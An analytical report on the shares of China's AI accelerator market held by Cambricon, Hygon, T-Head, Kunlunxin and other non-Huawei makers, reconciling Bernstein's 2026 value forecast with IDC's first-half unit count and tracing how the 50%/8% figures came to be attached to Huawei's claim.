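# Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei: their shares of China's accelerator market in the October 2026 reports

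## AI accelerators, their Chinese makers and how market share is counted

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built to train and run AI models, or the card that carries the chip. The American company Nvidia once dominated sales of accelerators in China. US export controls, which restrict sales of AI chips, chipmaking tools and memory to China, have since reduced Nvidia's supplies there, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have taken over much of the market. In early October 2026 the Chinese technology site 快科技 put Huawei's share of the Chinese market at 50% and Nvidia's at 8% (*华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达*, 2026), which leaves 42% for other suppliers.

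The same companies can rank in a different order depending on whether market share is measured by the number of accelerators shipped or by the estimated money spent on them. A count by the research firm IDC gave Nvidia 34% of China's AI chip market and Huawei 28% for the first half of 2026, as TechNode reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

### What the chips do

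Training means making a model. The accelerator takes in a batch of examples, computes the model's outputs, measures how far they are from the correct ones, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers), and repeats the cycle a vast number of times. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator is fast because it does many of these multiplications at once. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them, and the links matter about as much as the chips. Inference means running a trained model. A user sends a question, and the accelerator computes an answer without changing the parameters. This takes far fewer chips per job, but the processor has to read a language model's parameters from memory repeatedly as the text grows. This makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) important. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside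 the processor, and it is scarce in China.

Some accelerators are intended mainly for either training or inference. In Huawei's Ascend line, the 950PR is mainly for inference and the 950DT mainly for training, rotating chairman Eric Xu told reporters in a question-and-answer session published by 界面新闻 as *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. Market share figures count both uses together. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese vendors had passed half the market, but Nvidia still led where developers train the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware reported that China had to roll back demands for the use of domestic chips in training, while Chinese companies were catching up in inference.

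Accelerators also differ in design. A GPU is a parallel processor descended from graphics chips that can be programmed for many kinds of computation. Much AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs, which is one reason customers find it hard to switch to other chips. Non-GPU accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, give up some of that generality to devote more of the chip to AI arithmetic. IDC counts Nvidia's products as GPUs. Four Chinese makers, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, account for 95% of IDC's non-GPU class, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note on the IDC figures by the investment firm AdValorem.

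Journalists use these terms more loosely. In one passage on IDC's figures for 2025, Tom's Hardware says Huawei shipped "AI chips", T-Head "graphics cards", and Kunlunxin and Cambricon "GPUs". IDC classes all four companies' chips as non-GPU, so a reader who took the labels literally would misclassify the last three.

### Dies, chips and cards

A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into pieces called dies. The chip a customer buys is a package containing one or more dies, usually with HBM alongside. The chip sits on a board called a card, and several cards, often eight, go into a server.

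A vendor's market share can change considerably depending on whether a source counts chips or dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of chip sales, explains in its *Methodology* that Huang was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so the number of chips was three million. If one vendor sells 100 chips with two dies each and its only rival sells 100 with one die each, the first vendor has 50% of the market by chips but 67% by dies.

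Reports on China tend not to distinguish between chips and cards. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story on IDC's count for 2025, gives totals in cards and Huawei's shipments in chips, and treats the two as the same unit. The figures are comparable if every Huawei card carries one chip. Server sales are a less direct measure, because a server's price includes much besides accelerators. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs sells for about 38% more than the GPUs alone.

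### The Chinese makers

Huawei aside, these are the companies that recur in the counts of the Chinese market.

| Company | Owner or origin | Type of chip | Main or reported buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Independent company | Non-GPU accelerator | Large internet companies |
| Hygon | Independent company | GPU | Software, finance, manufacturing and retail firms, many still evaluating |
| T-Head | Alibaba | Non-GPU accelerator | Alibaba |
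| Kunlunxin | Baidu | Non-GPU accelerator | Baidu |
| Moore Threads | Independent company | GPU for graphics as well as AI | Operators of AI computing clusters |
| MetaX | Start-up | General-purpose GPU | Computing centres |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Start-up | GPU | ByteDance, among others |

T-Head and Kunlunxin are in-house chip units, each owned by a company that has a large cloud business and is the unit's main customer. The other chipmakers have to win orders from outside customers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that China's largest internet companies are rapidly expanding their use of processors from Huawei and Cambricon. The evidence for Hygon is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, a large number of whom were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and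 Cambricon, which does not mean they had ordered any. Iluvatar CoreX has shipped GPUs this year to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

Moore Threads, which the Chinese press often calls "China's Nvidia", sells GPUs and also whole clusters under the name Kuae, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Biren and Enflame compete for similar customers. All of these makers benefit from demand that has little to do with the merits of their chips. In 2025 local governments sped up construction of computing centres across the provinces, and many of the projects came with what Khaleej Times described as implicit directives to "buy Chinese".

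### Unit share and value share

Two formulas cover nearly all the published figures. Both apply to one market and one period.

> Unit share = accelerators the vendor shipped ÷ accelerators all vendors shipped
>
> Value share = the vendor's accelerator revenue ÷ all vendors' accelerator revenue

In a hypothetical market with two vendors, the first ships 20,000 accelerators at $30,000 each and earns $600 million, while the second ships 80,000 at $5,000 each and earns $400 million. The first vendor therefore has 20% of the market by units but 60% by value. Someone who wants to know how many machines in Chinese data centres run on a vendor's chips would look at unit share, while an investor would look at value share. Neither measures computing power, since one expensive accelerator may do the work of several cheap ones.

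The two shares differ only through price:

> Value share = unit share × (the vendor's average price ÷ the market's average price)

The average accelerator in the invented market costs $10,000. The first vendor charges three times that, and three times 20% is 60%.

A vendor can therefore gain market share by value without selling more chips, simply by raising prices. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reported that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose by about a third, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 yuan by the autumn, mainly because HBM had become more expensive. If a vendor with 30% of a market by value raised its prices by a third, its share would rise to about 36%, provided it sold the same number of chips and no rival followed. Rivals did follow Huawei, as Cambricon and others also changed their quotes, so the effect on Huawei's share must have been smaller.

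### What goes into a count

Market share also depends on the period an analyst chooses. Nvidia had 55% of units in IDC's count for 2025, against 34% for the first half of 2026, and its share could have fallen without any change in method. In April 2025 the US government banned Nvidia's H20, an accelerator weakened to meet US rules for China. From February 2026 it let Nvidia export small quantities of the stronger H200 to some Chinese customers. The months a count covers therefore determine which products Nvidia could legally export to China. Company accounts add a small complication, because Nvidia's financial year ends in January and its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI uses interpolation to spread its estimates over calendar quarters.

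AMarket share "for 2026" may be a forecast rather than a count. The 8% for Nvidia, for example, was an analyst's forecast from before the year began, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) on 5 December 2025. Forecasts can also change quickly. In June 2026 the Taipei research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers and Chinese internet companies' own chips to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market that year, Deng reported. By August TrendForce's figure was 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Some of the increase may come from a narrower definition, since the later report dealt with high-end servers.

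Counts are firmer but still rely heavily on estimates, because most chipmakers do not disclose how many accelerators they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's worldwide shipments by dividing revenue by estimated prices. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. For Cambricon, it starts from revenue and from the numbers of units made and sold that the company disclosed in its 2025 annual report. Although Nvidia discloses more than most chipmakers, Epoch AI's model came out about 15% below Nvidia's own figure for Blackwell GPUs. Estimates for the smaller Chinese vendors are probably no closer. Huawei's Eric Xu told 界面新闻 and other media that Nvidia's share in China is hard to work out, and said only that Ascend "should" be ahead on the data Huawei could gather.

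How in-house chips are counted matters most for T-Head and Kunlunxin. IDC ranks them alongside companies that sell to any buyer. TrendForce puts chips designed by Chinese internet companies in a separate category, which Deng reported at a forecast 23% of the 2026 market, with domestic chip suppliers at 56%. Leaving out the accelerators Alibaba makes for itself would understate how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones, because they do the same work as those it might have bought from Nvidia. But no rival could have won those orders, so counting the chips overstates T-Head's success in open competition.

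IDC's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how much counting in-house chip units changes market shares. Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards, including about 265,000 from T-Head, 116,000 from Kunlunxin and 116,000 from Cambricon. Cambricon's share of these shipments was 7% and Huawei's was 49%. Excluding T-Head and Kunlunxin, the two in-house units, would raise Cambricon's share to 9% and Huawei's to 64%. Shares by value are also difficult to calculate because a chip that is never sold has no market price, so the analyst has to estimate one. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates the cost of the components and adds the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google.

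A chipmaker's market share depends on whether the total includes foreign vendors. Huawei's 812,000 accelerators were about half of what Chinese vendors shipped in 2025 and about 20% of what all vendors shipped. Hygon's share for the same year is 5% in Khaleej Times and 2.1% in Tom's Hardware, very probably for the same cards, because only the second total includes Nvidia and its American rival AMD.

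### Who produces the figures

IDC is a global technology market research firm (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). Its shares of the Chinese accelerator market are unit shares, and they have become public mostly through Reuters reporters who saw the underlying reports. IDC measures other markets by value. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) ranks server vendors by revenue, so a market share attributed to IDC may be based on either units or revenue.

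DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher with a research arm, also estimates shipments, but only of high-end accelerators for cloud data centres. In *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), it forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million of these in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of the 1.65 million cards IDC counted for the same vendors and year. The restriction to high-end chips probably explains most of the gap, though the two firms' estimates may also differ for the same chips. The restriction also raises the shares of vendors that sell mostly high-end chips. DIGITIMES expected Huawei to take more than 50%.

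The brokerage Bernstein, which estimates the market by value, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025 at 40%, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC, which counts units, put it at 55%. If both were right about the same set of products, Nvidia's average accelerator in China would have sold for about a quarter less than the market average. That is possible, since the H20 was deliberately weakened, but the few known prices give it little support. Epoch AI puts the H20 at $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025, and Huawei's 950PR was priced at the equivalent of about $9,000 at the start of 2026. It is also unclear which Bernstein figure to compare with IDC's, because TMTPost reported in December 2025 that the firm estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at about 54%.

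## The report of 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia

Reports that reached Chinese readers in October 2026 gave Huawei 50% of China's accelerator market and Nvidia 8%, alongside a remark by Huawei's Eric Xu that contained no percentages. The figures match a forecast for 2026 that the brokerage Bernstein had made by December 2025. Accounts of that forecast also give dollar amounts for Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba and Baidu, which can be used to calculate the four companies' shares by value.

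### What Xu said

Xu and Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, took questions from reporters during Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. The Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 dates the conference to 17 September 2026. One reporter asked whether Huawei would sell its Atlas 950 system abroad, what share of the Chinese market it had, and how Xu saw China's progress towards making its own chips. In the transcript that 界面新闻 published, Xu answered the market-share question in one sentence, saying that Nvidia's share in China is very hard to count but that, on the data Huawei can gather, Ascend "should" already have passed it.

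Xu was invited to give a percentage but did not. Xu also did not specify a period or say whether the comparison was of chips shipped, money or computing power. The word 应该 ("should") expresses a probable conclusion here. A company that knew it led a rival by 50% to 8% would have little reason to hedge over which of them was ahead. The remark fits better with a narrower lead or a lack of data on Nvidia.

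Huawei also put the claim in a press release. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of the release and of an article in The Register, repeats Xu's caveat about the data and gives no percentage. On 10 October 虎嗅网 pointed out that the transcript disclosed neither Huawei's share nor its method of counting. A figure could have appeared on a slide or come from another speaker at the conference, but none of these accounts mentions one.

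In the same session, Xu told reporters that Ascend was far from meeting demand in China. Huawei was selling its inference chip, the 950PR, only in modest quantities, and expected to supply systems built on its training chip, the 950DT, in volume from the end of the year or early 2027. This shortage may matter more to the other Chinese makers than the comparison with Nvidia, because customers who cannot get Ascend chips have to buy from someone else.

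### How the percentages became attached to the claim

On 3 October 快科技 reported Xu's claim under a headline that opened with Huawei's name. Two paragraphs later, it said Ascend's share had reached 50%, overtaking Nvidia's 8%. The site credited "institutional statistics" and the latest data from Huawei Connect, but named no institution or speaker. It also gave 2022 shares of 95% for Nvidia and 3% for Ascend, with no separate source. Anyone reading quickly would take all four figures to be Huawei's.

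The site's later stories on the same remarks are inconsistent. 快科技's *华为徐直军：昇腾950超节点国内都不够用 没计划全面出海* (2026), published on 7 October, reported Xu's claim and caveat, explained that Huawei had released the exchange, and gave no percentages. A day later, 快科技 printed 50% and 8% again with the same vague credit, and changed Xu's comparison of market shares into one of popularity. On 30 November, it repeated the claim without percentages but based the comparison on comprehensive internal Huawei statistics, nearly the opposite of what Xu had said about the limits of the company's data.

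The 7 October story follows Huawei's material most closely, and it doesn't include the percentages. This suggests that 快科技 got them from somewhere else.

### The forecast behind the numbers

On 5 December 2025, TMTPost reported a Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have roughly 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia 8%. 快科技 printed both numbers ten months later. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story from 29 June, carried the same predictions, so Bernstein had apparently not revised them by the middle of the year.

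It is a strong inference that 快科技 took the numbers from Bernstein, directly or through other outlets, because both figures and the year match Bernstein's forecast, and "institution" is a natural word for a brokerage. Chinese media had also carried the forecast before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%*. Another institution could in principle have counted the market in 2026 and arrived at the same two figures, but the only known count from that October, IDC's for the first half of the year, had Nvidia ahead of Huawei.

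If the inference is right, 快科技 left out Bernstein's name and reported its forecast as a result. Bernstein made the forecast before the year began, and it covered the full year. 快科技 wrote that Huawei's share "has reached" 50% when three months of that year were left.

The Economist later published a chart showing the forecast for each company in dollars. It is unknown whether 快科技 relied on the chart or on older news stories. The amounts below are third-hand because they come from accounts of the chart, but they can be checked against the percentages that TMTPost reported months earlier.

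### The breakdown by company

The accounts give amounts for seven vendors but no total. Huawei's $12.1 billion is about half the market, so the whole market should be about $24.2 billion. The shares in the last column are each amount divided by that total. Sugon, listed in the same entry as Hygon, is a Chinese server maker.

| Vendor | Forecast sales in 2026 | Share of $24.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
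| Huawei | $12.1 billion | 50% |
| AMD (US) | $3.0 billion | 12% |
| Cambricon | $2.1 billion | 9% |
| Hygon with Sugon | $2.0 billion | 8% |
| Nvidia (US) | $2.0 billion | 8% |
| Alibaba | $1.2 billion | 5% |
| Baidu | $0.7 billion | 3% |
| Unnamed vendors | about $1.1 billion | 4 to 5% |

The calculation uses only Huawei's percentage, so its results for AMD and Nvidia can be checked against TMTPost's report. It gives 12.4% for AMD and 8.3% for Nvidia, compared with 12% and 8% in the report. The dollar amounts and the percentages therefore very probably come from the same forecast. If so, the percentages must be shares by value.

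Because Huawei's share is given as "roughly 50%", the market total is only approximate. If the market were $25 billion, AMD and Nvidia would have exactly 12% and 8%, and Huawei 48%. Cambricon's share would fall from 8.7% to 8.4%, and those of Hygon, Alibaba and Baidu would still round to 8%, 5% and 3%. Only the unnamed vendors' combined share would change much, rising from between 4% and 5% to nearly 8%.

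In this forecast, AMD takes more than a quarter of the 42% of the market not held by Huawei or Nvidia. The four named Chinese entries other than Huawei total $6.0 billion, or 25% of the market. Cambricon and Hygon (with Sugon) account for $4.1 billion of that, about two thirds, and the in-house chip units of Alibaba and Baidu account for the rest.

The unnamed vendors are probably Chinese too. Tom's Hardware reported that Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers to approach 80% of the market. The five named Chinese entries, including Huawei, make up 75%, and adding the unnamed vendors brings the total to about 80%. The obvious candidates are Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame, which Tom's Hardware calls the "four little dragons" of Chinese GPUs. On these figures, they and any others would share a little over $1 billion, less than Alibaba alone. If the unnamed vendors are all Chinese, Chinese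 makers other than Huawei would have close to 30% of the market.

Hygon's entry includes the server maker Sugon. If Bernstein counted complete Sugon servers, part of the $2.0 billion is for processors, memory and casings, and Hygon's accelerators are worth less than the table implies. The $0.1 billion gap between Cambricon and Hygon is too small to rank them in any case. Alibaba's entry depends on how Bernstein priced chips that Alibaba makes mostly for itself. IDC found that Alibaba's T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards as Cambricon in 2025, but Bernstein forecasts that Alibaba's sales in 2026 will be little more than half of Cambricon's. Some of that reversal could be explained by fast growth at Cambricon, a low price for T-Head's chips, or Bernstein leaving out some of Alibaba's internal use.

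### AMD in second place

The forecast ranks AMD, an American company, second in a market that US export controls have largely closed to Nvidia. TMTPost's report also lists AMD and Cambricon as the likely second and third largest vendors, so the ranking is not an error in later accounts of the chart. Bernstein apparently expected AMD to keep selling in China while Nvidia's sales collapsed.

Other evidence makes this doubtful. AMD supplied 4% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by The Decoder. To reach 12% of the market by value, AMD would have to keep that unit share and charge three times the average price, or raise its unit share steeply within a year under export rules that also apply to its chips.

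A newer forecast leaves even less room for AMD. In August 2026, TrendForce expected Nvidia and AMD together to fall to 10% of the Chinese market for the year, according to *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026). Bernstein's figures for the two add up to 20%, and its 12% for AMD alone is more than TrendForce's combined share. TrendForce and Bernstein may define the market differently, since TrendForce's figure seems to refer to high-end servers. But TrendForce's forecast is later and could draw on seven months of 2026 data, so AMD's $3.0 billion looks like the least reliable number in the breakdown.

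If AMD sold nothing in China and nobody replaced its chips, the market would shrink to $21.2 billion and every other vendor's share would rise by about a seventh. Cambricon would have 10%, Hygon 9%, Alibaba 6% and Baidu 3%. If Chinese makers won AMD's orders instead, the gains would go to those with chips to deliver, which cannot be identified from the forecast.

### Conflicting accounts of Bernstein's figures

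Reports disagree about Bernstein's estimates for earlier years. TMTPost reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's share was 66% in 2024 and about 54% in 2025. ABC News reported that Nvidia had about 40% in 2025 and Huawei had roughly the same. Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* also cites Bernstein as saying that Huawei's share rose to match Nvidia's. These figures cannot all come from one set of estimates, because Nvidia and Huawei cannot each have 54% of the market.

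*The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) gives a third version, with Nvidia's share at 39% in 2024. The year is probably wrong, because TMTPost and Tom's Hardware both report 66% for 2024, and 39% is very close to the figure ABC News reported for 2025.

The conflict between 54% and 40% for Nvidia's 2025 share is harder to settle. Bernstein may have lowered its estimate after the year ended, which would be normal, since the figure reported on 5 December covered an unfinished year. But the 2026 forecast was the same in June as in December, and a brokerage that had just cut its 2025 estimate by 14 points might be expected to change the next year's too. One of the outlets may instead have reported a number with a different definition. The two reports that put Huawei level with Nvidia better support a figure of about 40%, but the question remains unresolved.

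The estimate of the smaller vendors' growth depends on Nvidia's share in 2025. If Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40%, all other suppliers shared about 20%, and a rise to 42% in 2026 would roughly double their combined share in a year. If Nvidia had 54%, the others' 2025 share cannot be calculated without Huawei's share, which TMTPost did not report.

Some accounts of the breakdown also give domestic suppliers a 56% share, which does not fit the other figures. The named Chinese vendors alone add up to 75%, or 67% if Alibaba and Baidu are left out as in-house suppliers. The 56% may come from TrendForce's June forecast, which put Chinese chip suppliers at the same share and counted the internet companies' own chips separately.

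A second possible source of the 56% is an earlier Bernstein report on China's AI chips, which projected that domestic vendors' share of the market would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027. Bernstein expected the increase to come from better local chips and more domestic production on 7-nanometre processes, which are some years behind the most advanced. This projection is inconsistent with the newer forecast for Huawei and Nvidia, although Park quotes the two together as though they were compatible. A market that is about 80% Chinese in 2026 would have to swing back towards foreign suppliers to be 55% Chinese in 2027. The source of the 56% is unresolved, but the figure should not be used with the dollar amounts.

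### The forecast against the events of 2026

Nvidia's accounts give some support to the low figure for its sales. 虎嗅网 reported that H200 shipments under the US licences for China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. That is less than $890 million. Bernstein's figure of $2.0 billion for the year is consistent with this, since it averages $500 million a quarter. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre computing out of its revenue forecast for the following quarter. These figures cover only licensed sales, though, and ABC News noted several recent cases of suspected smuggling, so more Nvidia chips could be entering China than its accounts imply.

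Huawei's $12.1 billion is less certain. Huawei would have to sell about a million 950PR cards to earn that much at the autumn price of more than 80,000 yuan (roughly $12,000). It shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025 by IDC's count, and Park wrote that a shortage of HBM might keep it from making even a million Ascend chips in 2026. More expensive products would help, such as the 950DT, for which 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reported quotes above 250,000 yuan. But Xu did not expect volume supply of 950DT systems before the end of the year.

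If Huawei sold $10 billion instead of $12.1 billion and the others sold what Bernstein expected, Huawei's share would drop to 45%. Cambricon's and Hygon's shares would each rise by about a percentage point, even though their sales would be unchanged.

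## IDC's count for the first half of 2026 and why it differs

On 13 October 2026, Reuters reported on an IDC count of the accelerators shipped in China from January to June. Nvidia led with 34%, six percentage points ahead of Huawei, whereas Bernstein's forecast for the year gave Huawei 50% and Nvidia 8%. The smaller Chinese makers are also in a different order from Bernstein's, with Alibaba's T-Head ahead of Cambricon and Hygon.

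### Shipments by vendor

*2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) is the fullest retelling of the Reuters story and gives a market total of 2.008 million accelerators. Reuters published unit figures for Nvidia and Huawei but only rounded percentages for the next four vendors. A reporter for the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily saw IDC's data, and the newspaper's article, *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), put T-Head at 133,000 units and Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads at between 50,000 and 100,000 each.

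Combining the two accounts narrows the possible shipment figures. Cambricon's 5% is rounded, so its share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5% of the market, or 90,000 to 110,000 units, but the newspaper's range excludes the top of that span. The newspaper lists Moore Threads after Hygon, apparently in order of size, so Moore Threads probably shipped no more than Hygon did.

| Vendor | Unit share | Accelerators shipped, January to June 2026 |
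|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 7% | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 70,000 to 90,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 50,000 to 70,000 |
| All others, including Moore Threads | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than in the first half of 2025. None of the accounts names the other two.

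A digest at the top of a 虎嗅网 article wrongly says that two in-house chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, have together overtaken Nvidia. Their combined share is 11%, and the claim is true only if Huawei's 28% is added, for a total of 39%.

### The 19% without names

The vendors outside the six that Reuters named shipped as many accelerators as T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon combined. Chinese makers accounted for most of those shipments. 金证研's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an industry review that draws on IDC's data, puts Chinese makers at about 64% of the first-half market and the five largest of them at about 47%. That leaves about 17 percentage points for other Chinese makers and about two for foreign suppliers other than Nvidia, presumably mostly AMD.

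Chinese makers other than Huawei therefore held about 36% of the market, and nearly half of that belonged to companies missing from the Reuters list. Moore Threads accounts for roughly three percentage points. The other 14 points, about 280,000 accelerators, are harder to attribute. The accounts name six of IDC's 11 Chinese suppliers, including Moore Threads. If the remaining five each shipped fewer than 50,000, as the newspaper's account suggests, their combined total was under 250,000, which is too few to make up the 280,000. Either some makers outside the 11 sell a fair number of accelerators or the 64% is slightly too high.

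Bernstein forecast that unnamed vendors would have only 4 to 5% of the market by value, compared with 17% by units for the unnamed Chinese makers in IDC's count.

### GPUs and other accelerators

IDC divides the 2.008 million accelerators into 991,000 GPUs, down 26% from a year earlier, and 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, up almost 80%. Non-GPU accelerators outnumbered GPUs for the first time, but only by 25,000 units. That is less than half of Hygon's shipments, so IDC could reverse the order by reclassifying one small vendor. The growth rates are better evidence of a shift to non-GPU products than the lead is. According to 劉, IDC reported that government bodies, internet companies and telecoms operators had adopted these products.

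Nvidia made 678,000 of the GPUs. If other foreign suppliers had 2% of the market, or about 40,000 units, Chinese GPU makers shipped around 270,000. Hygon and Moore Threads account for perhaps 120,000 of these, leaving about 150,000 for companies such as MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on a claim, which several outlets have credited to IDC, that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon ship about 95% of the non-GPU class. Their published shares of the whole market add up to 44%, and the class makes up 50.6% of the market, so the four should have about 87% of the class, or 88% if T-Head is counted at a full 7% of the market instead of at 133,000 units. Rounding cannot explain the gap. Even if Cambricon and Kunlunxin each shipped 100,000 accelerators, the top of the newspaper's range, the four would total 905,000, or 89% of the class, short of the 965,000 needed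 for 95%.

IDC may have calculated the 95% from revenue or over a different period. It may also have counted Hygon as a non-GPU maker somewhere in its data, since adding Hygon's units would raise the share to about 93%. The company figures deserve more weight, because two news organisations saw the underlying data and their numbers agree. Other reports of the 95% add no evidence, since they all go back to IDC. The smaller makers shipped about 50,000 non-GPU accelerators in six months if the share was 95%, and about 130,000 if it was 87%.

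### Two rankings of the same companies

Among Chinese vendors other than Huawei, Bernstein ranks Cambricon first by forecast sales, followed by Hygon with Sugon, Alibaba and Baidu. IDC ranks Alibaba's T-Head first by units, followed by Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon. Cambricon is near the top of both rankings, but T-Head is two places higher in IDC's and Hygon is two places lower.

A difference between value and units could produce exactly this kind of reshuffle, if Hygon's products are expensive and T-Head's are cheap. Dividing the forecast by the count shows how large the differences in price would have to be:

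> Implied price = forecast sales for the year ÷ accelerators shipped in the year

IDC's count covers only half the year, so the table gives two results for each vendor. The first assumes that the vendor ships nothing after June, which gives an upper limit on its price. The second assumes that it ships as many accelerators in the second half as in the first. Where the count gives only a range, the calculation uses the midpoint.

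| Vendor | Forecast sales in 2026 | Price if nothing ships after June | Price if the second half equals the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.0 billion | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| Huawei | $12.1 billion | $21,200 | $10,600 |
| Cambricon | $2.1 billion | $22,100 | $11,100 |
| Hygon with Sugon | $2.0 billion | $33,300 | $16,700 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | $1.2 billion | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | $0.7 billion | $8,800 | $4,400 |

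The last column is more realistic, and if anything its prices are too high. 劉 reports that IDC expects full-year shipments to grow by 19% in 2026. That would bring them from about 4 million in 2025 to nearly 4.8 million, with more than 2.7 million in the second half of 2026.

For Huawei, the forecast and the count can both be about right. Its implied price of $10,600 lies between the early and autumn prices of the Ascend 950PR, about $9,000 and $12,000. A separate revenue figure gives a similar result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders already received from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the $7.5 billion by the 812,000 accelerators that IDC counted for Huawei in 2025 gives about $9,200 each.

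Cambricon's implied price is close to Huawei's, which is plausible for two companies selling non-GPU accelerators to the same large internet companies.

Hygon's implied price per accelerator is about 50% higher than Cambricon's. The obvious explanation is that Hygon's entry in the forecast may include Sugon servers. If Hygon sold 120,000 accelerators a year at Cambricon's implied price, it would earn about $1.3 billion, hardly more than the forecast for Alibaba. Hygon may therefore rank second by value in large part because of Sugon's servers.

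For T-Head to rank first by units and third by value, its chips must be worth about 40% as much as Cambricon's. This is plausible given a 虎嗅网 report that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, put T-Head's annualised chip revenue in March 2026 on the order of ten billion yuan, or roughly $1.5 billion. Spread over 266,000 chips a year, that is about $5,600 each. Kunlunxin's implied price is slightly lower than T-Head's. Both prices could be low because the chips are less powerful or because of how Bernstein valued in-house use, but the dollar amounts don't distinguish between these causes.

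Price, and to a lesser extent Sugon, can thus explain the order of the Chinese companies, but price cannot reconcile Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia with IDC's count, so the two cannot describe the same sales. Bernstein forecast $2.0 billion for the full year, and IDC counted 678,000 accelerators in the first six months. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, that would be under $3,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 costs $10,000 to $13,000, and at that price $2.0 billion would buy 150,000 to 200,000 chips, less than a third of IDC's count.

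Shipments in the second half of 2026 cannot explain the difference either. Even if Nvidia ships nothing in those months, it will finish the year with 14% of units, based on IDC's forecast of nearly 4.8 million accelerators for 2026. IDC does not appear to expect that, since it forecasts only a 9% fall in GPU shipments for the year. Nvidia alone shipped about 2.2 million GPUs in 2025, so a 9% fall means at least 2 million in 2026, including at least a million in the second half.

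Dividing Bernstein's sales figures by IDC's unit counts gives an implausibly low price per accelerator for Nvidia and an implausibly high one for AMD. The two percentage points of the market left over in IDC's count allow AMD only about 80,000 accelerators a year, so Bernstein's $3.0 billion for AMD would mean more than $35,000 each. The price is also too low for the smaller Chinese makers. Bernstein's $1.1 billion for the vendors it did not name, divided by about 680,000 accelerators a year, is about $1,600 each. Either these companies grew much faster than Bernstein expected or IDC's count includes many cheap cards.

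### What Nvidia's 34% might contain

IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to iFeng's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). Nvidia had not answered a request for comment when the story appeared.

Nvidia's accounts make the figure more puzzling. NVIDIA (2026) reported that it shipped no Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, compared with $4.6 billion worth in the same quarter a year earlier. It had not yet earned any revenue under its H200 licences and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. Each H200 also had to pass an inspection in the United States on its way to the customer, which exposed it to a 25% US tariff.

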